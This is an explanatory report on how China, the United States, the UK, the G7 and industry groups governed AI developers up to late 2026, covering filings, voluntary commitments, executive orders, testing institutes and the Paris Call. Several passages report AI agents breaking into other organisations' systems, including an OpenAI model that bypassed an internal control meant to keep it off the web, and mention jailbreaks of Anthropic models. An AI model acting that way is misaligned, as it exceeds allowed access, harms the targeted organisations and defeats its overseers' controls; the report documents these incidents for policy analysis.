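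Much of the Initiative concerns power between states. It supports equal rights to develop AI and a larger role for developing countries, and it opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, probably a reference to American limits on chip exports. The Initiative is not binding. Two weeks after announcing it, China attended the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration. China has since set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which shares some of the Initiative's aims and opened in Shanghai in July 2026, as IAPP (2026) reports.

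Chinese companies made their main collective promise in December 2024, more than a year after the Interim Measures took effect. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set up safety teams, have red-teaming experts test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and study the risks of new applications such as agents.

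Some of these promises repeat legal duties, but others go further. For instance, the signatories promised "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", a subject the Interim Measures do not address. The promises require no outside testing and set no penalty for breaking them.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds that the Chinese commitments closely resemble those that mostly Western companies had made in Seoul that May. The main difference is that the Seoul companies promised to define intolerable risks and decide in advance what to do if a model reached them, while the Chinese text only calls for "realistic safety risk baselines". Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have seen firm red lines as too restrictive while it was relying on AI for economic growth.

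Singer also expects the promises to matter more than their wording suggests, because the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance that organised them. In 2019 and 2020, working groups in the same alliance wrote recommendations and a self-discipline pledge that became a basis for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. These voluntary measures may not have caused the rules, however, since the alliance may have announced early what the government already intended to do.

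### The rules in December 2026

The filing system has grown quickly. The 2024 review counted 302 filed services by the end of that year, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 a year later. By 31 October 2026 it had reached 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had also registered 955 applications that call a filed model, through a simpler procedure than a full filing. Applications already on offer must display the name of their model and the filing or registration number.

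These totals count the companies that have completed a procedure, and many others apparently had not followed the rules. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the CAC announced the results of the first stage of an enforcement campaign, which had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The number of products is more than six times the number of services and applications on the CAC's lists even three months later.

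Since September 2025, separate rules have required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) identifies labelling as a main driver of stricter enforcement in 2026. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised apps for labelling failures, including Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator.

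Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI and raised some of the law's fines. These changes affect generative AI providers directly because the Interim Measures use that law's penalties.

Newer rules fill some of the gaps left in 2023. Measures from March 2026 require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Some activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review. Rules for AI companions and other services that imitate human interaction followed in April and took effect on 15 July. In September the government published a third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Mills reports that it now covers agents and open-source models.

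A person harmed by a chatbot may also go to court, but under a recent opinion of the Supreme People's Court, they must prove that the provider was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the court's commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

China still has no general AI statute comparable to the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, its national planning agency called for faster work on one.

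## What did the United States ask of AI companies?

The US government mostly asked AI companies to cooperate, while China made them test their chatbots and file them with the government. The main US exception in 2023 was an order by President Biden that made some developers report on their work, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In 2026 the Trump administration set up voluntary arrangements, but in June it also issued an order that took two models off the market for more than two weeks.

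### The NIST framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards agency NIST published in January 2023, divides the work of managing risk into four functions.

| Function | What the organisation does | What an employer with a CV-sorting tool might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and decides how much risk to accept | Name a manager who can withdraw the tool |
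| Map | Works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | Notice that the tool learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | Compare rejection rates for equally qualified men and women |
| Manage | Decides which risks to deal with first, and acts | Retrain the tool, add human review or stop using it |

Governing applies throughout the other three functions, and the organisation is supposed to repeat those three as the system or its use changes. NIST divides the four functions into about 70 specific outcomes, and each organisation decides which ones matter for its systems.

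The organisation also decides how much risk is too much, because NIST sets no figures. China's standards committee, by contrast, set a pass mark of 90 per cent for a chatbot's answers. Two employers could both follow NIST's framework even if one tolerated a small gap between the rejection rates of men and women and the other tolerated none, although discrimination law would still apply to them. NIST does not inspect or certify the framework's users. A company that follows it has a process for dealing with risk, but its systems are not necessarily safe.

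### The White House commitments

The companies that went to the White House in July 2023 made eight promises, set out in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to:

1. red-team their models, with help from outside experts, for dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying and bias;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
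3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for people to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
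8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises require specific actions. A company that promises to protect its model weights must limit access to staff who need it for their jobs and run a programme to detect insider threats. Other promises are almost impossible to break, such as the promise to work on medical uses of AI, which a company would probably do anyway because hospitals will pay for them.

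Several promises are also narrower than they appear. The third covers only unreleased weights, so Meta could sign it and still publish its models' weights. The fifth excludes text, so companies need not mark essays written by a chatbot. Under the sixth, companies publish their tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as they judge disclosure to be "responsible".

Fifteen companies had signed voluntary commitments to the White House by September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The later signatories included firms with different businesses, such as the chipmaker Nvidia and the business-software company Salesforce. Wang and colleagues argue that some of the promises did not suit every signatory. For example, a promise to guard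 model weights means little from a company that develops few models.

The White House changed the scope of the commitments between the first two rounds. In July, the promises about particular models applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company behind its rivals could have released its best model yet without having to red-team it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text, instead covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. This made little difference to companies at the frontier, but the promises could now apply to smaller developers such as Cohere and Stability. Neither version covers models already on the market or new models weaker than the company's best.

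The September text also has more qualifications. Companies promised to share information only in ways consistent with privacy law and their "contractual obligations", so a company could cite a confidentiality agreement as a reason to withhold information. They would consider each listed danger only "where relevant" to the model's capabilities and use. This makes sense for an image generator, which does not need to be tested for its ability to find software flaws, but the company decides which dangers are relevant.

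In both versions, the companies intended to keep their promises until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Nobody set up a system to monitor the companies in the meantime.

Wang and colleagues found the eight promises too vaguely worded to show what would count as keeping them. To score the companies, they had to break the promises down into 30 yes-or-no questions. The average score was 53 per cent.

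### Executive Order 14110

The disclosure requirements in Biden's October 2023 order were based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose these requirements on companies within 90 days.

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists what developers of potential dual-use foundation models had to report:

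- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the models' weights, and how they protected those;
- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make them safer.

Because companies had to report planned training, the government could learn of a powerful model before it existed. But the reporting section did not require companies to run any tests. NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming, and until it did, companies had to report the results of "any" relevant tests they had conducted. A company that had not tested its model for help with biological weapons would have had no results to send. The section also did not give officials the power to block a model whose results alarmed them.

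Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duties applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models can raise concerns about pathogens even when they are much smaller than a chatbot.

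Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The rule covered clusters in a single data centre with fast connections between machines and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at this threshold would take about twelve days to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable, though real training runs fall well short of full speed. The government would therefore know about most of the places where someone could train such a model, as well as the companies that intended to do so.

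Some of the work that the order gave to federal agencies could have led to duties for companies later.

| Who was affected | What the order involved | Did it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the most powerful models | Reports on training, weights and red-team results | Yes, through the Commerce Department |
| Owners of very large computing clusters | Reports on location and computing power | Yes, through the Commerce Department |
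| US cloud companies | Reports on foreign customers who train large models, and identity checks on resellers' foreign customers | Only once Commerce had proposed and finished regulations |
| Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Safety guidelines that drew on the NIST framework | Only if the government later made the guidelines mandatory |
| NIST and the Department of Energy | Testing guidelines, and tools to detect nuclear, biological and other threats | No |
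| The Treasury | A public report on AI-related cybersecurity in finance | No |

The provision on critical infrastructure shows how voluntary guidance can become binding. Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to incorporate the NIST framework, as appropriate, into its safety guidelines. Within a further 240 days, the White House was to coordinate steps to mandate all or part of those guidelines. An electricity company for which the framework had been optional could then have faced a legal duty based on it.

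Biden's use of the Defense Production Act was controversial. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that earlier presidents had used the law for tangible crises of supply and production, and that parts of the order went beyond the president's authority. Biden tried to meet this objection in the order by tying the reports to the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. A request for information is also easier to defend than an order to change a product. But the reporting duty was still legally weaker than one passed by Congress for the purpose, because it relied on a disputed reading of an old law.

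### What survived January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The reporting duties had existed for less than fifteen months.

Wang and colleagues point out that revoking the order did not undo the companies' commitments, and no federal regulation has since covered substantially the same issues. The companies' stated intention therefore still stands, at least on paper. The clause on duration does not specify whose regulations count, so a company that sells in Europe could argue that the AI Act has already replaced some of its promises. The promises' survival does not show that they were stronger than the order, because the government could never enforce them, whereas the order imposed duties that Trump had to revoke it to end.

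The NIST framework also remained in place, since it did not depend on Biden's order. NIST had separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every leading developer or require the test results to be public.

### The June 2026 order on early access

The Trump administration became more interested in testing models after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. In an order signed on 2 June, Trump asked for early access to such models but did not require it.

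Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners might include banks or power companies that want to fix their software before criminals can use the model to attack it. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

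The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. This is a more direct way to find dangerous models than the count of computing operations that Biden's order used. But developers could calculate for themselves whether they had crossed Biden's threshold, whereas now they have to ask whether a model is covered. The test also measures only one kind of danger, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered.

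The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. It warns that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. Collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could also make those systems a target.

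The public cannot easily judge how the scheme works. According to reports cited by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the administration completed the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a coalition of advocates on 9 September, asked Trump to release it.

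### Export controls on two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred everyone who was not a US national from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban extended to foreign employees of American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users, so the next day it suspended both models for everyone.

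Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the company argued in reply that the risks were no different from those of models already on sale, and that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users.

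According to Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Department eased its restrictions on 26 June by letting a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without an export licence. On 30 June, the department lifted the remaining restrictions on both models.

This was the first time that the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. It was unclear whether the law allowed this. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. But someone who uses a model over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights, and those answers do not exist until the person asks a question. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the rules a strained fit for this reason. A Biden-era regulation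 would have put some model weights on the export-control list, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that the June directive amounted to the mandatory preclearance that Trump's order had just disclaimed, with even less process. This reads too much into the order, which provides only that its own section on frontier models does not authorise a licensing requirement. The Commerce Department was using a separate power. The argument is persuasive about the companies' position, however, because a developer that has watched the government take a rival's product off the market may not feel free to decline a "voluntary" review.

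### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. According to news reports summarised in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the main author. He circulated a draft before a White House lunch, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, although both had made the July 2023 commitments.

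The administration was under pressure to act. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and congressional elections were five weeks away. In a September poll, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

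*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each of the accord's four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | Its job | What the companies agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
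| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and ensure that they do not hack into other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
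| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the work, receive the auditors' reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies will hire auditors a month before the deadline for having minimum standards for the auditors to check. They set those standards themselves, although they have agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published accounting rules. Without an equivalent for AI, an auditor could find that a company's controls work as designed even though the design is poor. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

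Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that these did not always work. For example, the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. For companies like these, an outside check on existing controls could be more useful than a promise to have them.

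### The promises of 2023 and 2026 compared

The two sets of promises have similar origins, but only five of the sixteen earlier signatories also signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. SpaceX was the accord's only new signatory.

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | 6 companies |
| Main subjects | Testing, security, labelling, public reports and research | Internal controls and who checks them |
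| Deadlines | None for particular steps | December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Role of outsiders | Experts help to test models | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Who receives the results | The public, through reports on new models | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

The accord is more precise about organisation. For example, whether a company has hired an auditor by the new year is a yes-or-no question. The 2023 commitments give more detail about some of the safety work, such as which dangers to test for and what to publish. They also cover subjects missing from the accord's four layers, including watermarks and discrimination. Neither document sets a limit on acceptable risk.

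The accord also goes further than the 2023 commitments on verification. In 2023, outside experts were to look for flaws in models, but nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept their promises. An external auditor could do part of that checking. But the company hires the auditor, and the accord's four layers do not require the findings to be published. Outsiders may therefore learn that an audit took place but not its result, whereas the 2023 commitments at least promised public reports on each important new model.

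Neither document carries a penalty. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of naming about ten people to oversee the effort. In 2023 the White House wrote that managing AI's risks "will require new laws", but the accord suggests only that it "may make sense" to put its steps into law over time.

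## What did the United Kingdom and the G7 do without new laws?

In 2023 the UK government told existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, and it set up an institute that tests powerful models if their developers agree. It put no new legal duties on AI developers, not even a duty to report like the one in US President Biden's order. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies that includes the UK and the US, published a voluntary code for developers. Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to bind the leading developers by law, but as of December 2026 its government has not introduced a bill.

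### Five principles and no new regulator

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) came out on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It is a white paper, a statement of policy that often comes before a bill, but this one announced that there would be no bill at first. Regulators would instead apply five principles in their own sectors:

- safety, security and robustness (systems should work reliably and resist attack);
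- appropriate transparency and explainability (people should know when an organisation uses AI and, where it matters, how the system reaches its results);
- fairness (systems should not discriminate or undermine people's legal rights);
- accountability and governance (somebody should answer for the system);
- contestability and redress (people should be able to challenge a harmful decision).

Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, argued that legislating too early could unduly burden businesses. The government also feared that rigid rules would make it harder to respond to later advances. It wanted to regulate uses of AI because the same chatbot is far riskier when it gives medical advice than when it summarises an article, and it thought that existing regulators understood those uses best. France, Germany and Italy made a similar argument about the EU's AI Act eight months later.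 The UK, which had left the EU, also hoped that lighter rules would attract AI companies.

The government conceded that existing law was a "complex patchwork" and that businesses found it confusing. Its remedy was a central team to monitor risks and help regulators coordinate. It also expected to later give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles well without one. Rishi Sunak's government had not created that duty when it lost power in July 2024.

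The principles gave regulators no new powers. Wiggin, a law firm, names the Equality and Human Rights Commission among the bodies that were supposed to apply them. If an employer's CV-sorting tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men, the Commission cannot punish the employer for failing the fairness principle. It must suspect a breach of the Equality Act 2010, which bans sex discrimination in recruitment, and can then investigate and require the employer to plan a remedy. If the tool marks applicants down for the typeface of their CVs, the Commission could probably do nothing, because the Equality Act does not protect people from unfair treatment that is merely arbitrary. The "due regard" duty would not have closed this gap, because it would have affected how regulators used their powers without adding to them.

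### The turn to frontier models

Dividing regulation by sector also means that no regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model before someone puts it to use. In April 2023, less than a month after the white paper, the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, where "frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models, and it was recruiting researchers to test those models for dangerous abilities.

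Donelan also asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before an international summit that autumn. The government described nine kinds of practice that such a policy might contain, including protecting model weights, monitoring misuse and deciding in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published policies by 27 October. Outsiders could now compare the companies and hold each one to what it had published. But each company decided what its policy said, and no rule required it to comply with the request.

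### The Bletchley summit

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the EU agreed a joint declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters). The United States and China both signed it.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous abilities where "context-appropriate", which left companies to judge how much to disclose. The declaration imposed no duties on companies and created no body to monitor them. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments, without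 China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help to test important models before and after release.

Just before the summit, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and experts wrote to Sunak to call it a missed opportunity. They complained that large technology companies dominated the event, and that its focus on remote catastrophes pushed aside people whom AI was already harming, such as workers dismissed by an algorithm. In London on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, suggested that the threat is already existential for a patient who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Companies made further safety commitments at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, but Computer Weekly notes that critics found that summit insufficiently inclusive too.

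The organisers deliberately chose a narrow subject. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as identifying "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", and describes the discussion as "broad and inclusive". Before the summit, the government said it did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought other international forums and national policies could deal with them better. The declaration also mentions fairness, bias and privacy.

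The organisers reasonably gave a two-day meeting one subject, and few governments were then working on weapons or loss of control. These dangers also look less speculative now than they did in 2023, because OpenAI's models have since broken into Hugging Face. But the organisers' answer depends on whether the other policies were adequate. The UK's policy for a rejected job applicant was the white paper, which gave the applicant no new rights, while frontier risks got an institute with its own staff and budget.

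### What the institute can and cannot do

At the summit the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Its researchers, for example, try to get round a model's safeguards and check whether it could help someone make a pathogen or attack a computer network. They also study how to test models better and share what they learn with other governments. The institute needs the developer's permission to test a model before release. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can use legal powers against a developer that refuses to cooperate.

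| | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model for testing | Asks the developer | Can require it |
| Documents about a model | Asks the developer | Can demand them |
| Changes to a model | Recommends them | Can order them |
| Keeping a model off the market | No power | Can restrict access |
| Fines | No power | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The table makes the UK look weaker than it is in practice, because the AI Office has few staff to use its powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, says the British institute has world-class technical capacity, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Companies have also kept cooperating with it. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister,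 told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute already had pre-release access to recent leading models from developers including Google DeepMind.

In an exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. The member said that some of the flaws might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. Anthropic may have fixed the worst flaws first, so the release does not prove that it ignored the warning. But if it had, the institute could not have stopped the launch.

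Another parliamentarian asked in January 2026 how the government could delay or ban a model that the institute thought might seriously help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan replied that the government believed in regulating AI "at the point of use", and pointed to laws for particular sectors, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Narayan did not identify a power to block a release. Sector laws may work for a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, but they offer little help against a person who downloads a model in secret. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when they cause harm.

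In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute, but gave it no power to compel companies to do anything. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the institute would work more closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, and that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This partly supported the complaint about Bletchley, because the UK's best-equipped AI testers would now spend even less time on problems like unfair hiring software.

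The change came days after a summit in Paris where the UK and the US declined to sign an international declaration on AI, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

### The bill that has not appeared

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. After Labour won, the government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, that it would seek to establish suitable legislation. It has since moved away from the idea. In July 2025, the government was asked whether the institute would get statutory powers and answered that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI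 Security Institute* (2025).

The King's Speech of May 2026 announced a bill on regulation and growth. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), the government said it would create "sandboxes" across the economy. In a sandbox, a business can try out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. Sandboxes make it easier to launch AI products, but they do not require frontier developers to test their models.

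Parliamentary committees have continued to press the government on AI regulation. The House of Commons science committee asked ministers whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with duties in proportion to risk. The government's reply on 20 November again stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

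Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come before a national AI law. He hopes the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China, will agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, during the UK's presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. In the meantime Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations.

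There is a case for seeking an international agreement first, because most frontier developers are based abroad and a company could respond to a strict British law by launching elsewhere. But the EU did not wait for one, and the G20 works by consensus, so any member can delay the Compact. Burnham acknowledged that governments might need to start on safeguards before the summit. Business Quarter reports that there is no timetable for a bill.

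The UK has made some binding rules that affect AI. A minister quoted by Westminster Brief cited government powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to extend duties on illegal content to chatbots not previously covered. A cybersecurity bill now before Parliament would cover data centres and require the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures address chatbot content and the security of essential services, but leave the testing of frontier models voluntary for developers.

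### The G7's code and its reports

The G7 published its code of conduct on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 leaders began that May at a summit in the Japanese city. The code asks organisations that develop advanced AI systems to:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks before release and throughout a system's life;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
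3. publish what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
4. share information and report incidents to one another, governments and researchers;
5. adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management;
6. protect systems against hackers, intruders and insiders;
7. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content, where technically feasible;
8. prioritise research on reducing risks;
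9. prioritise systems that help with problems such as climate change and disease;
10. help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate;
11. control the data that goes into their systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Much of the G7 code repeats what companies had promised the White House in July. The main additions are the disclosure of risk-management policies and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. The code also places more emphasis on what happens after release, which matters because users often find flaws that testers missed. But it has no thresholds or penalties, and each country can decide how to implement the actions.

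At first it was hard to tell who was following the code. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting scheme in which organisations answer a common set of questions, such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, but not Meta. Several were Japanese, including Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank.

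Because the companies answer the same questions, they are easier to compare than they were when each published a separate policy before Bletchley. A customer can see, for instance, whether a developer uses outside testers. But the OECD does not audit the answers, so a report may look good as much because it is well written as because the company's practices are sound. Companies lose little by not taking part, and those with the weakest practices have the most reason not to.

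### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting of governments, companies and researchers that produced another pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The UK was not on that list, although Burnham had joined the meeting by phone or video. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, includes the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone.

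The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and share warnings about serious incidents. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This is one of the more useful promises, because a model can cause damage before its release, as an OpenAI model did in July. But the developers did not say what would require them to shut a model down, and they cannot control copies of a model once they have published its weights. On open-weight models, they only acknowledged the risk that people will remove the safeguards.

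Some of the promises depend on rules that may not exist. The signatories committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. The AI Act already binds developers in France, Finland and the Netherlands, but no UK authority has set binding safety standards for frontier models, so the commitment requires little of developers there. Developers also agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them grounds to refuse.

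The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the version that Canada published omits the word. Neither version assigns anyone to verify that companies keep these promises. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the pledge is weak. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, observes that it is also unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how much they can achieve without the two leading AI powers.

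The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but neither the US nor China signed. Google and Meta did not sign either, although both had joined the White House accord six weeks earlier.

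## What did industry and non-profit groups promise?

Companies and non-profit groups also ran their own projects in 2023. They shared warnings about flaws in their models, wrote advice on releasing models, built a common safety test and published a standard for managing AI. Campaigners collected signatures for a pause in development. Few of these projects assigned anyone to check what companies did afterwards.

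| Project | Began | Who took part | Main product | Checks on participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | More than 30,000 signers | A call to stop training the most powerful models | None |
| Statement on extinction risk | May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives | A one-sentence warning | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Four developers, later six | Shared warnings, research grants and technical reports | Evidence of safety processes on joining |
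| Partnership on AI's guidance | October 2023 | Companies, researchers and non-profit groups | Advice on releasing models | None |
| MLCommons safety group | October 2023 | Companies, universities and civil society | A test that grades chatbots | The test itself |
| AI Alliance | December 2023 | More than 50 organisations | Open tools and models, later policy advocacy | None at launch |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Any organisation that pays for an audit | A certificate | Regular audits |

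### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum five days after making their promises at the White House. They had promised there to share information about risks, and the Forum gave them a place to do it. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum still had six members in June 2026, according to its director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026).

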